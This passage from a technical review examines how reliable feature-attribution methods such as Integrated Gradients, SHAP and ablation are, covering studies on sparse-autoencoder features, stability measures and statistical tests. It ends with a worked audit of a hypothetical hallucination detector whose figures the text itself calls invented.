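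*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, October 2026) covers a case where analysts have even less information. It studies features found by sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a language model's internal activations as combinations of a few features out of thousands. Researchers often look for features that are active when the model behaves in a certain way, then try to change that behaviour by strengthening or removing those features.

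Guo and colleagues use "attribution" to mean the first-order effect of a specified change, not an IG score. This effect is the change in the activations multiplied by the gradient of the output and averaged over prompts. They show that observed activations and outputs generally don't determine it.

Suppose a model has two activations, h₁ and h₂, and h₂ equals 5 on every observed prompt. If the output always equals h₁ on these prompts, the function could be F = h₁ + c(h₂ − 5) for any number c, because the added term is zero whenever h₂ is 5. Raising h₂ by 1 would change the output by c, so the observations are consistent with h₂ having an effect of any size, positive or negative.

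The general result depends on the following conditions:

- The average change must have a component in a direction in which the observed activations never vary.
- The set of functions under consideration must include the true one and allow any linear function (plus a constant) to be added to its members.
- The functions must be smooth, and certain averages of the activations, gradients and changes must be finite.

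Each group in the evaluation contained at most eleven prompts, so its activations could vary in at most ten directions. Steering adds to the activations along a feature's direction, and nearly all of a typical steering change lay outside the directions in which the group varied. A larger sample of prompts might vary in more directions, so these results don't prove that activations in general vary in so few.

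The result does not apply to an analyst who can compute the model's gradients, as IG requires, because the gradients determine the first-order effect. In tests on four pairs of language models and autoencoders, gradients correctly predicted the sign of the effect for 91–97% of single-feature removals that had any effect, compared with 17–35% for predictions from a linear fit to observed activations. Unlike IG, the gradient predictions use the gradient at the actual activations and the exact change that the researchers later make.

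### Removing a feature and measuring the effect

An ablation removes a feature, or replaces it with a fixed value, and measures how the output changes. For a linear classifier, replacing a feature with its baseline value lowers the output by exactly the feature's IG attribution.

When features interact, IG and ablation can disagree even if both are correct. For min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of zero and the input (1, 3), IG gives 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. But setting either feature to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, so both have an ablation effect of 1. IG divides the total change in output between the features, while each ablation measures the whole drop from removing one feature. A low correlation between IG scores and ablation effects therefore does not always mean that IG has failed.

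*Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield et al., 2026) compared IG with ablations in two language models, Gemma-4-E4B-it and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The models judged whether the writer of a personal story was in the wrong, with or without the user suggesting that the writer was. For each fixed response, the researchers trained a small module to edit the activations at every token so that the model's next-token probabilities matched those under the other prompt.

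They used IG to divide the resulting improvement among the edits, with no edits as the baseline. They then removed one edit at a time and measured how much of the match was lost. The study thus tests the attributions of learned edits at token positions, not of the input tokens themselves. Both the baseline and the ablations use zero as the reference value for an edit.

For each response, Im and colleagues tested the five edits with the largest absolute attributions and five random ones. The median rank correlation between attribution and ablation effect was 0.58 for Gemma and 0.68 for DeepSeek. The corresponding correlations for edit size alone were 0.36 and 0.53, so IG added some information beyond edit size.

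However, the choice of edits makes a high correlation more likely. If the top five edits all had larger positive attributions and effects than the random five, but IG ordered the edits within each group no better than chance, the expected correlation would still be about 0.76. The medians are therefore good evidence that IG can find edits with large effects, but weak evidence that it ranks them correctly. When Im and colleagues included every token in ten random responses, the correlation was lower, though they give no figure. They suspect that most tokens have such small attributions that their order is mostly noise.

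They also tested the attributions on the original model. High attributions were concentrated on the question and on filler tokens such as line breaks and punctuation. Swapping the model's own activations at these positions between the two prompts closed 16% of the gap in next-token probabilities for Gemma and 19% for DeepSeek. Across their tests, swapping at such positions closed about 2.3 to 8.1 times as much as swapping at the same number of random positions. This is stronger evidence than the attributions alone that the model uses these positions, although most of the gap remained.

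### Agreement between methods is not enough

In another October 2026 study, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared SHAP, IG and a simpler gradient method with interventions on GPT-2 Small. They used sparse-autoencoder features to classify film-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative. They divided the data into three parts:

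| Part | Sentences | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 47,144 | Fitting the classifiers, setting the IG baseline and choosing the size of the interventions |
| Validation | 10,102 | Choosing classifier settings and features, and measuring accuracy |
| Held-out | 10,103 | Computing attributions and measuring the effects of interventions |

This division prevents the researchers from choosing features or settings on the same sentences they use to judge the attributions. It doesn't measure stability between splits, because they evaluated only attributions computed on the held-out part.

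For a small neural classifier with 116 features, the three methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. The researchers then raised each feature's activity in GPT-2 at the last token and measured how much the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed. The absolute effects correlated with absolute IG attributions at only 0.28. With signs kept, the correlation was −0.05, indistinguishable from zero.

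These results show that agreement between methods is poor evidence that the methods have found the features with the largest effects. But the results are not a clean test of IG, because the attributions explain a separate classifier, while the effects come from GPT-2. The classifier and GPT-2 may rely on different features.

Another problem with the signed comparison is that the sign of each global attribution is essentially random. The baseline was the mean of 100 training sentences, and the researchers averaged the signed attributions over 2,000 held-out sentences from the same source. In their linear classifier, each global attribution is therefore the feature's weight times the difference between two sample means that differ only by chance. Steering adds a positive amount to the feature, so its effect in a linear model has the same sign as the weight. The classifier's weights had a correlation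 of 0.41 with the signed steering effects, compared with −0.05 for IG.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew which features had changed. When they added a clause with a sentiment word, SHAP and IG identified the changed features with an AUC of 0.79. When they deleted a sentiment word, the AUC was at most 0.52, close to chance, even though GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of cases. They suggest that deleting a word changes many features slightly.

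### Tasks with known attributions

Synthetic data offer another check because their designer knows which features determine the labels. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, May 2026) generated three classification tasks with 20 features, most of them pure noise. For each task, it trained neural networks and compared five attribution methods against scores derived from the formula that generated the labels.

| Task | Network accuracy | Rank correlation of IG with the known scores | Share of IG attribution on noise features |
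|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 92.1% | 0.559 | 24.5% |
| Sparse nonlinear | 85.1% | 0.403 | 45.3% |
| Interactions | 84.0% | 0.432 | 52.6% |

The correlations look low partly because the noise features all tie at a true score of zero. In the linear task, five features matter and the other 15 are noise. If IG ranked the five perfectly but gave the noise features small, unequal scores, the correlation could reach only about 0.76. In the other two tasks, each class score depends on only two to four features, so the limit drops to between 0.52 and 0.70.

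The known scores also describe the data rather than the trained network. On the nonlinear tasks, the networks fitted their noisy training labels perfectly, so they may have learned to use some of the noise features. If so, those features should receive some attribution. The known scores for these tasks also use the slope at the input, whereas IG averages slopes from the baseline to the input, so the two can differ even for a perfect network.

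Katakam's own method had the highest rank correlation on all three tasks, at 0.707, 0.516 and 0.534. It filters each gradient using the main patterns in the training gradients, which suppresses the noise features. This helps identify which features determine the labels, but it could hide a network's reliance on noise. An analyst would have to change the noise features and measure the network's output to tell whether IG or the filter describes the network better.

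### Removal also needs a reference

An ablation has to replace the removed feature with something, so it also requires choosing a baseline. Xie and Al-Moubayed set features to zero. Katakam replaced features with their training means in a separate test on real data. Guo and colleagues describe both options for sparse-autoencoder features.

In a linear classifier, the effect of an ablation depends on the replacement value just as an IG attribution depends on the baseline. In the hallucination detector, replacing a word overlap of 0.2 with 0.6 lowers the logit by 0.6, which matches the feature's attribution of +0.6 with a baseline of 0.6. Replacing it with zero raises the logit by 0.3, which matches the attribution of −0.3 with a baseline of zero.

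IG and ablation can disagree even in a linear classifier if they use different baselines. An analyst checking IG should therefore ablate each feature by replacing it with its IG baseline value, then repeat both calculations with another plausible baseline. Some replacements also create inputs that never occur in practice, such as a long answer with a recorded length of zero. In a nonlinear classifier, the effect measured on such an input is real but may be a poor guide to how the classifier treats ordinary answers.

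## When is the variation large enough to undermine an explanation?

Suppose the average attribution to the uncertainty feature in the hallucination detector falls from 0.9 on validation data to 0.6 on test data, while the total over all features stays at 2.0. The feature's share of the total drops from 45% to 30%, which undermines a claim that uncertainty accounts for nearly half of the score. A claim that uncertainty raises the score still holds, and the feature may still rank first.

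*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of neural networks, defines stability as robustness to changes that should not affect the result, such as a new random seed or a paraphrased input. To list those changes, an analyst first has to state the claim that the attributions are supposed to support.

### Four claims and what defeats them

A claim that a feature pushes the output towards a class depends only on the sign of the feature's attribution. The attribution can halve, or drop from first to fourth in the ranking, without affecting the claim. The claim fails if the sign reverses on another subtask or with another plausible baseline. The analyst also has to say whether the claim is about the average attribution or the attribution in every response. If a feature's attributions are normally distributed with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation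 of 0.5, about 16% of responses have a negative one.

Variation undermines a claim that a feature is among the top k only if it moves the feature out of the top k, so changes in order within the top k don't matter. The main danger is a near tie between places k and k + 1, because a tiny change can swap the two features. *Top-k Feature Importance Ranking* (2025) assumes that the top k features have no ties, which may not be true of real data.

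In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) propose a way to find how far down a ranking the order is reliable. They ran three explanation methods with a random component (LIME, SHAP and DiCE) 50 times on each example, which gave each feature a distribution of scores. They define the distance between two distributions as 1 minus the ratio of the area under both curves to the area under at least one of them. A ranking is k-stable if every pair of features in its top k is at least a chosen distance apart. In synthetic data, k fell as they added features within the same range of importance, because the scores lay closer together.

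Plain IG gives the same scores on every run, so an analyst would have to use bootstrap distributions of the global attributions instead. For two normal distributions, each with a standard deviation of 0.03, a gap of 0.12 between the averages gives a distance of 0.98, and a gap of 0.03 gives 0.55.

The claim that a feature is the most important one fails if another feature overtakes it, even by a small margin. Changes further down the ranking do not affect the claim. It is therefore especially likely to fail when the top features are nearly tied, when the baseline changes, or when the model is retrained, since retraining can reorder correlated features without affecting accuracy.

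A claim that a feature accounts for a certain share of the total attribution can fail even if the feature's own attribution stays the same. If the uncertainty feature keeps an attribution of 0.4 while the total rises from 1.0 to 1.4, its share falls from 40% to 29%. Multiplying every attribution by the same number leaves the share unchanged. The analyst has to state a tolerance for changes in the share, such as five percentage points, and whether the total sums signed or absolute attributions.

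### Why one threshold cannot serve all four claims

If the top two of 20 features swap places, the claim about which is most important no longer holds, but the rank correlation only drops to 0.998. If the top five stay in place and the bottom 15 reverse their order, the correlation drops to 0.16, yet every claim about the top five can still hold. Even their shares of the total attribution stay the same if the bottom features have only exchanged scores. A correlation threshold low enough to accept this harmless reversal would also accept the swap that makes a claim false.

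The measure of agreement has to match the claim. Krishna and colleagues define signed rank agreement as the share of the top k features that have the same sign and the same position in both sets of attributions. With k = 1, it tests whether both sets have the same top feature with the same sign. It would be too strict for a claim about which features are in the top five, because it counts a feature that changes position as a disagreement even if it stays in the top five.

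A significance test doesn't settle whether attributions agree across splits either. Suppose a feature's average attribution is 0.40 on 150 validation examples and 0.32 on 150 test examples, with a standard deviation of 0.4 in each split. The difference is −0.08, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.01. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not significant, but it also includes a fall of 0.17, more than 40% of the validation value. There are too few examples to tell whether the splits agree.

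To show agreement, the analyst must first choose the largest difference that would not undermine the claim. If this margin is 0.05, an equivalence test with an error rate of 5% requires the 90% interval for the difference to lie between −0.05 and 0.05. With 150 examples per split, the interval extends about 0.076 to either side of the observed difference, so the test can't show agreement even if the two averages are identical. With 2,000 examples per split, it extends 0.021 to either side.

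With large samples, by contrast, a difference can be statistically significant but too small to matter. For example, with 20,000 examples per split, a difference of 0.01 is 2.5 standard errors from zero but well within the margin.

### Changes that an attribution should reflect

Some changes in an attribution are correct. Suppose a small edit lowers a response's logit from 3.0 to 0.2, and the logit at the baseline is −0.5. The detector flags both versions, but by completeness the attributions must add up to 3.5 before the edit and 0.7 after it, so the same attributions can't be correct for both.

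Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-Based Explanations*, argued that an explanation should vary where the classifier's behaviour differs. They trained a small network to separate two rings of points, then moved some points slightly. The network still predicted the same class for each moved point, but some of these points produced internal activations that resembled those for the other class.

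They therefore proposed three measures, each of which divides the relative change in the attributions by a different quantity. Relative input stability divides it by the relative change in the input, relative representation stability by the relative change in the network's internal activations, and relative output stability by the change in its logits. Each measure takes the largest ratio over slightly altered inputs that keep the same predicted class. Despite the names, a high value means instability. If the attributions change by 20% when the input changes by 2%, relative input stability is 10. If the same alteration changes the internal activations by 40%, relative representation stability is 0.5, which suggests that the attributions changed because the activations did.

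Agarwal and colleagues tested six methods, including IG, and a random control on three tabular datasets. None was completely stable. SmoothGrad did best on the measures that account for the network's activations or outputs. But these measures use the percentage change in each feature's attribution, so a rise from 0.001 to 0.003 counts as 200%, even if it affects none of the claims above.

In their benchmark *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) also kept an altered input only if the network's top class was unchanged, but they made much larger changes. They rotated photographs by 15 degrees, shifted them by 20 pixels, brightened them by half, added noise or compressed them heavily, and they reported how many altered photographs they kept. For each of these, they compared its attribution map with the original photograph's by structural similarity (a measure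 of matching local patterns), rank correlation and the overlap of the 100 highest scores among 150,528 input values.

The table shows results for IG with a zero baseline, averaged over four networks. The published correlations use a scale where 0.5 means no relation. The table converts them back to the usual scale and gives the published overlaps as approximate counts.

| Dataset | Structural similarity | Rank correlation | Shared among the top 100 |
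|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.71 | 0.21 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 22 |
| COCO | 0.70 | 0.16 | 10 |

On ImageNet and COCO, about nine in ten of the top values changed even though the predicted class did not. The remaining overlap is not accidental, since chance would give an average of 0.07 shared values. Grad-CAM, which scores coarse regions of the image, had a rank correlation of 0.93 on ImageNet.

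These averages may not describe IG fairly. Rotating a photograph by 15 degrees moves a point 80 pixels from the centre by about 21 pixels. The study doesn't mention rotating the attribution maps back, and without that step even a map that followed the object perfectly would score badly. The networks also had no additional training for CIFAR-10 or COCO, and their new output layer for COCO was apparently untrained.

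The rates of unchanged predictions are also strange. According to the supplement to *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, the ImageNet networks kept their predicted class for 36–68% of rotated photographs and 70–73% of noisy ones, but for fewer than 0.1% of shifted, brightened or compressed ones. Image networks usually still recognise a photograph after a 20-pixel shift, so these rates may come from a processing error. The supplement's combined scores for IG on ImageNet also differ from the main results, averaging 0.53 rather than 0.46.

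Noise on ImageNet is the most informative condition, because the objects stay in place and most predictions stay the same. IG's combined score, the average of the three measures, was 0.61 to 0.77 under noise and 0.47 to 0.50 under rotation. Grad-CAM scored 0.82 to 0.92 under noise. Because the correlation is rescaled, even unrelated rankings add about 0.17 to the combined score.

Even if we keep only cases where the predicted class stays the same, the network's behaviour can still change, as in the edited response with logits of 3.0 and 0.2. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest also limiting how much the network's confidence may change.

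Myana and colleagues mathematically separate legitimate change from gradient noise for their variant of IG, which uses weights to divide changes in output among the features. When the input moves, part of the shift in attributions comes from dividing the new output changes using the old weights. They consider this part the response a faithful method should show. The rest comes from the new weights, which contain useful information about the features but also irregularities in the gradients.

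In Myana and colleagues' measurements, the gap in stability between plain IG and the variant also depends heavily on the measure. On ResNet101, the largest absolute change in the attributions under slight noise was about 8,000 times as large for plain IG as for the variant. Relative input stability, which accounts for the size of the attributions, differed by a factor of only 28. Across six networks, plain IG's relative input stability ranged from 19 to 134. They don't describe discarding images whose predicted class changed, so some of this instability may be a correct response to a new prediction.

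### An audit procedure

An analyst can test a claim with the following steps:

1. Write down the claim, the output it concerns, the attribution method and every baseline before looking at the results. A claim about stability must also name its method, according to the position paper *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*. It compares three chest X-ray networks with nearly perfect accuracy scores. One attribution method ranked InceptionV3 as the most stable, and another favoured DenseNet201.
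2. Check the numerical error by doubling the number of integration steps. The remaining change must be small compared with the margin that matters for the claim.
3. Compute attributions for every combination of split, subtask and baseline. Each combination is one cell of the audit. The classifier must be the same in every cell, and a retrained version needs a new audit.
4. Bootstrap the examples in each cell to get an interval for the quantity in the claim, such as the lead of the top feature over the runner-up.
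5. Compare the results with a reference level, such as attributions from networks with random weights or the agreement between random halves of one split.
6. Test the claim by ablation, using the same baselines as for IG.

The classifier must stay fixed across bootstrap samples. *RoSHAP* (2026) refits the classifier to each resampled dataset, so its distributions also include variation from retraining, which is irrelevant to a claim about one deployed detector.

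Every cell needs its own interval because attributions can vary widely between inputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) measured the effects of connections inside the language model GPT-2 small. The standard deviation across inputs was often about half the average for an exactly computed effect, and often more than the average for a gradient-based estimate. If input attributions varied as much as the gradient-based estimates, a cell with 100 examples would have a standard error of at least 10% of the average. Resampling a dataset doesn't help with a claim about a single example. For that case, *Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) offers a test of whether one feature is significantly important and a confidence interval for its score.

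A claim that covers every cell passes only if every cell passes. This rule needs no correction for multiple tests, because one failed cell is enough to reject the claim. It does require more data. If each of six independent cells had an 80% chance of passing, all six would pass only 26% of the time.

Ablation can test a claim about the top k features by testing them together. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) mask all but the selected features and record the classifier's prediction. They then restore up to r of the masked features at random and count how often the prediction stays the same. In one example, a network correctly predicted "sea turtle" from the selected parts of a photograph, but restoring three more parts changed the prediction to "coral reef".

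To estimate this rate to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, they need

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

random trials. For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% probability, 738 trials are enough, however many features there are. The test shows whether the selected features are sufficient for a stable prediction. It doesn't show whether they would be the top k on another split.

### A worked audit

Suppose the hallucination detector is now a small neural network with the same five features. Its operators want to claim that uncertainty pushes flagged responses towards the verdict "hallucinated" and is the most important feature. They choose two baselines in advance: the mean of the faithful training responses, and all zeros. They leave hallucinated responses out of the mean because they want to know how flagged responses differ from faithful ones.

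The attributions explain the logit for 400 flagged responses from each of three subtasks in both the validation and test data. With two baselines, this gives 12 combinations of split, subtask and baseline. The sign of a feature's average attribution gives its direction, and the absolute value of that average determines its rank. Doubling the number of integration steps changes no average by more than 0.002.

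The table shows the average attribution of uncertainty and of the closest competing feature, which is word overlap when using the mean baseline and length when using the zero baseline. All figures are invented.

| Subtask and split | Uncertainty, mean baseline | Word overlap, mean baseline | Uncertainty, zero baseline | Length, zero baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, validation | 0.52 | 0.31 | 1.08 | 1.31 |
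| Question answering, test | 0.47 | 0.33 | 1.05 | 1.34 |
| Data-to-text, validation | 0.61 | 0.28 | 1.17 | 1.62 |
| Data-to-text, test | 0.58 | 0.30 | 1.12 | 1.65 |
| Summarisation, validation | 0.79 | 0.46 | 1.41 | 1.38 |
| Summarisation, test | 0.74 | 0.49 | 1.35 | 1.43 |

Uncertainty has a positive average in all 12 cells. The smallest average is 0.47, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.52, so the claim about direction holds for these baselines. The 12 results are not independent, because every cell uses the same network and every response appears under both baselines.

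With the mean baseline, uncertainty ranks first in all six cells. Its smallest lead is 0.14, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.20. With the zero baseline, uncertainty ranks first in only one of six cells, by 0.03, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.09. Length ranks first in the other five, and the interval for its lead excludes zero in each.

The operators then compute attributions for 20 copies of the network with random weights. With the zero baseline, length ranks first in 13 of them, compared with the four expected if every feature were equally likely to rank first. Its high rank in the trained network therefore partly reflects how far response lengths are from zero. With the mean baseline, uncertainty ranks first in only five copies, so its first place in the trained network mostly results from training.

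Ablation supports the same interpretation. In all three subtasks and both splits, replacing the uncertainty feature with its mean-baseline value lowers the logit more than doing the same to any other feature. When the replacement value is zero, length has the largest effect.

The operators can therefore report that uncertainty is the most important feature of flagged responses, but only if they state that the comparison is with the average faithful response.

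Suppose an explanation claims that uncertainty accounts for about 40% of the total, within five points. If the mean baseline gives a share of 36% on the question-answering test data, with an interval from 34% to 38%, the data don't establish the claim because the interval extends below 35%. A share of about 30% with the zero baseline would contradict the claim.

The operators might also have to withdraw the claim about direction because of one cell. Suppose uncertainty averaged −0.12 on the test summaries with the mean baseline, and the interval ran from −0.17 to −0.07. The claim would then be false for summaries, even though 11 of the 12 signs agreed. The operators could restrict it to the other two subtasks, but they would need new data to test the restricted claim, because they chose it after seeing the result. If the interval ran from −0.28 to 0.04 instead, the claim would be unproven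 for summaries, and more responses might show whether it holds.

The claim that uncertainty is the most important feature would fail if word overlap clearly ranked above it in any of the six cells with the mean baseline. The claim would also lose its practical value if another feature ranked first when the baseline was the median of the faithful responses instead of their mean.

Ablation could overturn the explanation even if all 12 cells agreed. If replacing uncertainty with its baseline value raised the logit on average, the operators would have to withdraw the claim that high uncertainty leads the detector to flag these responses.
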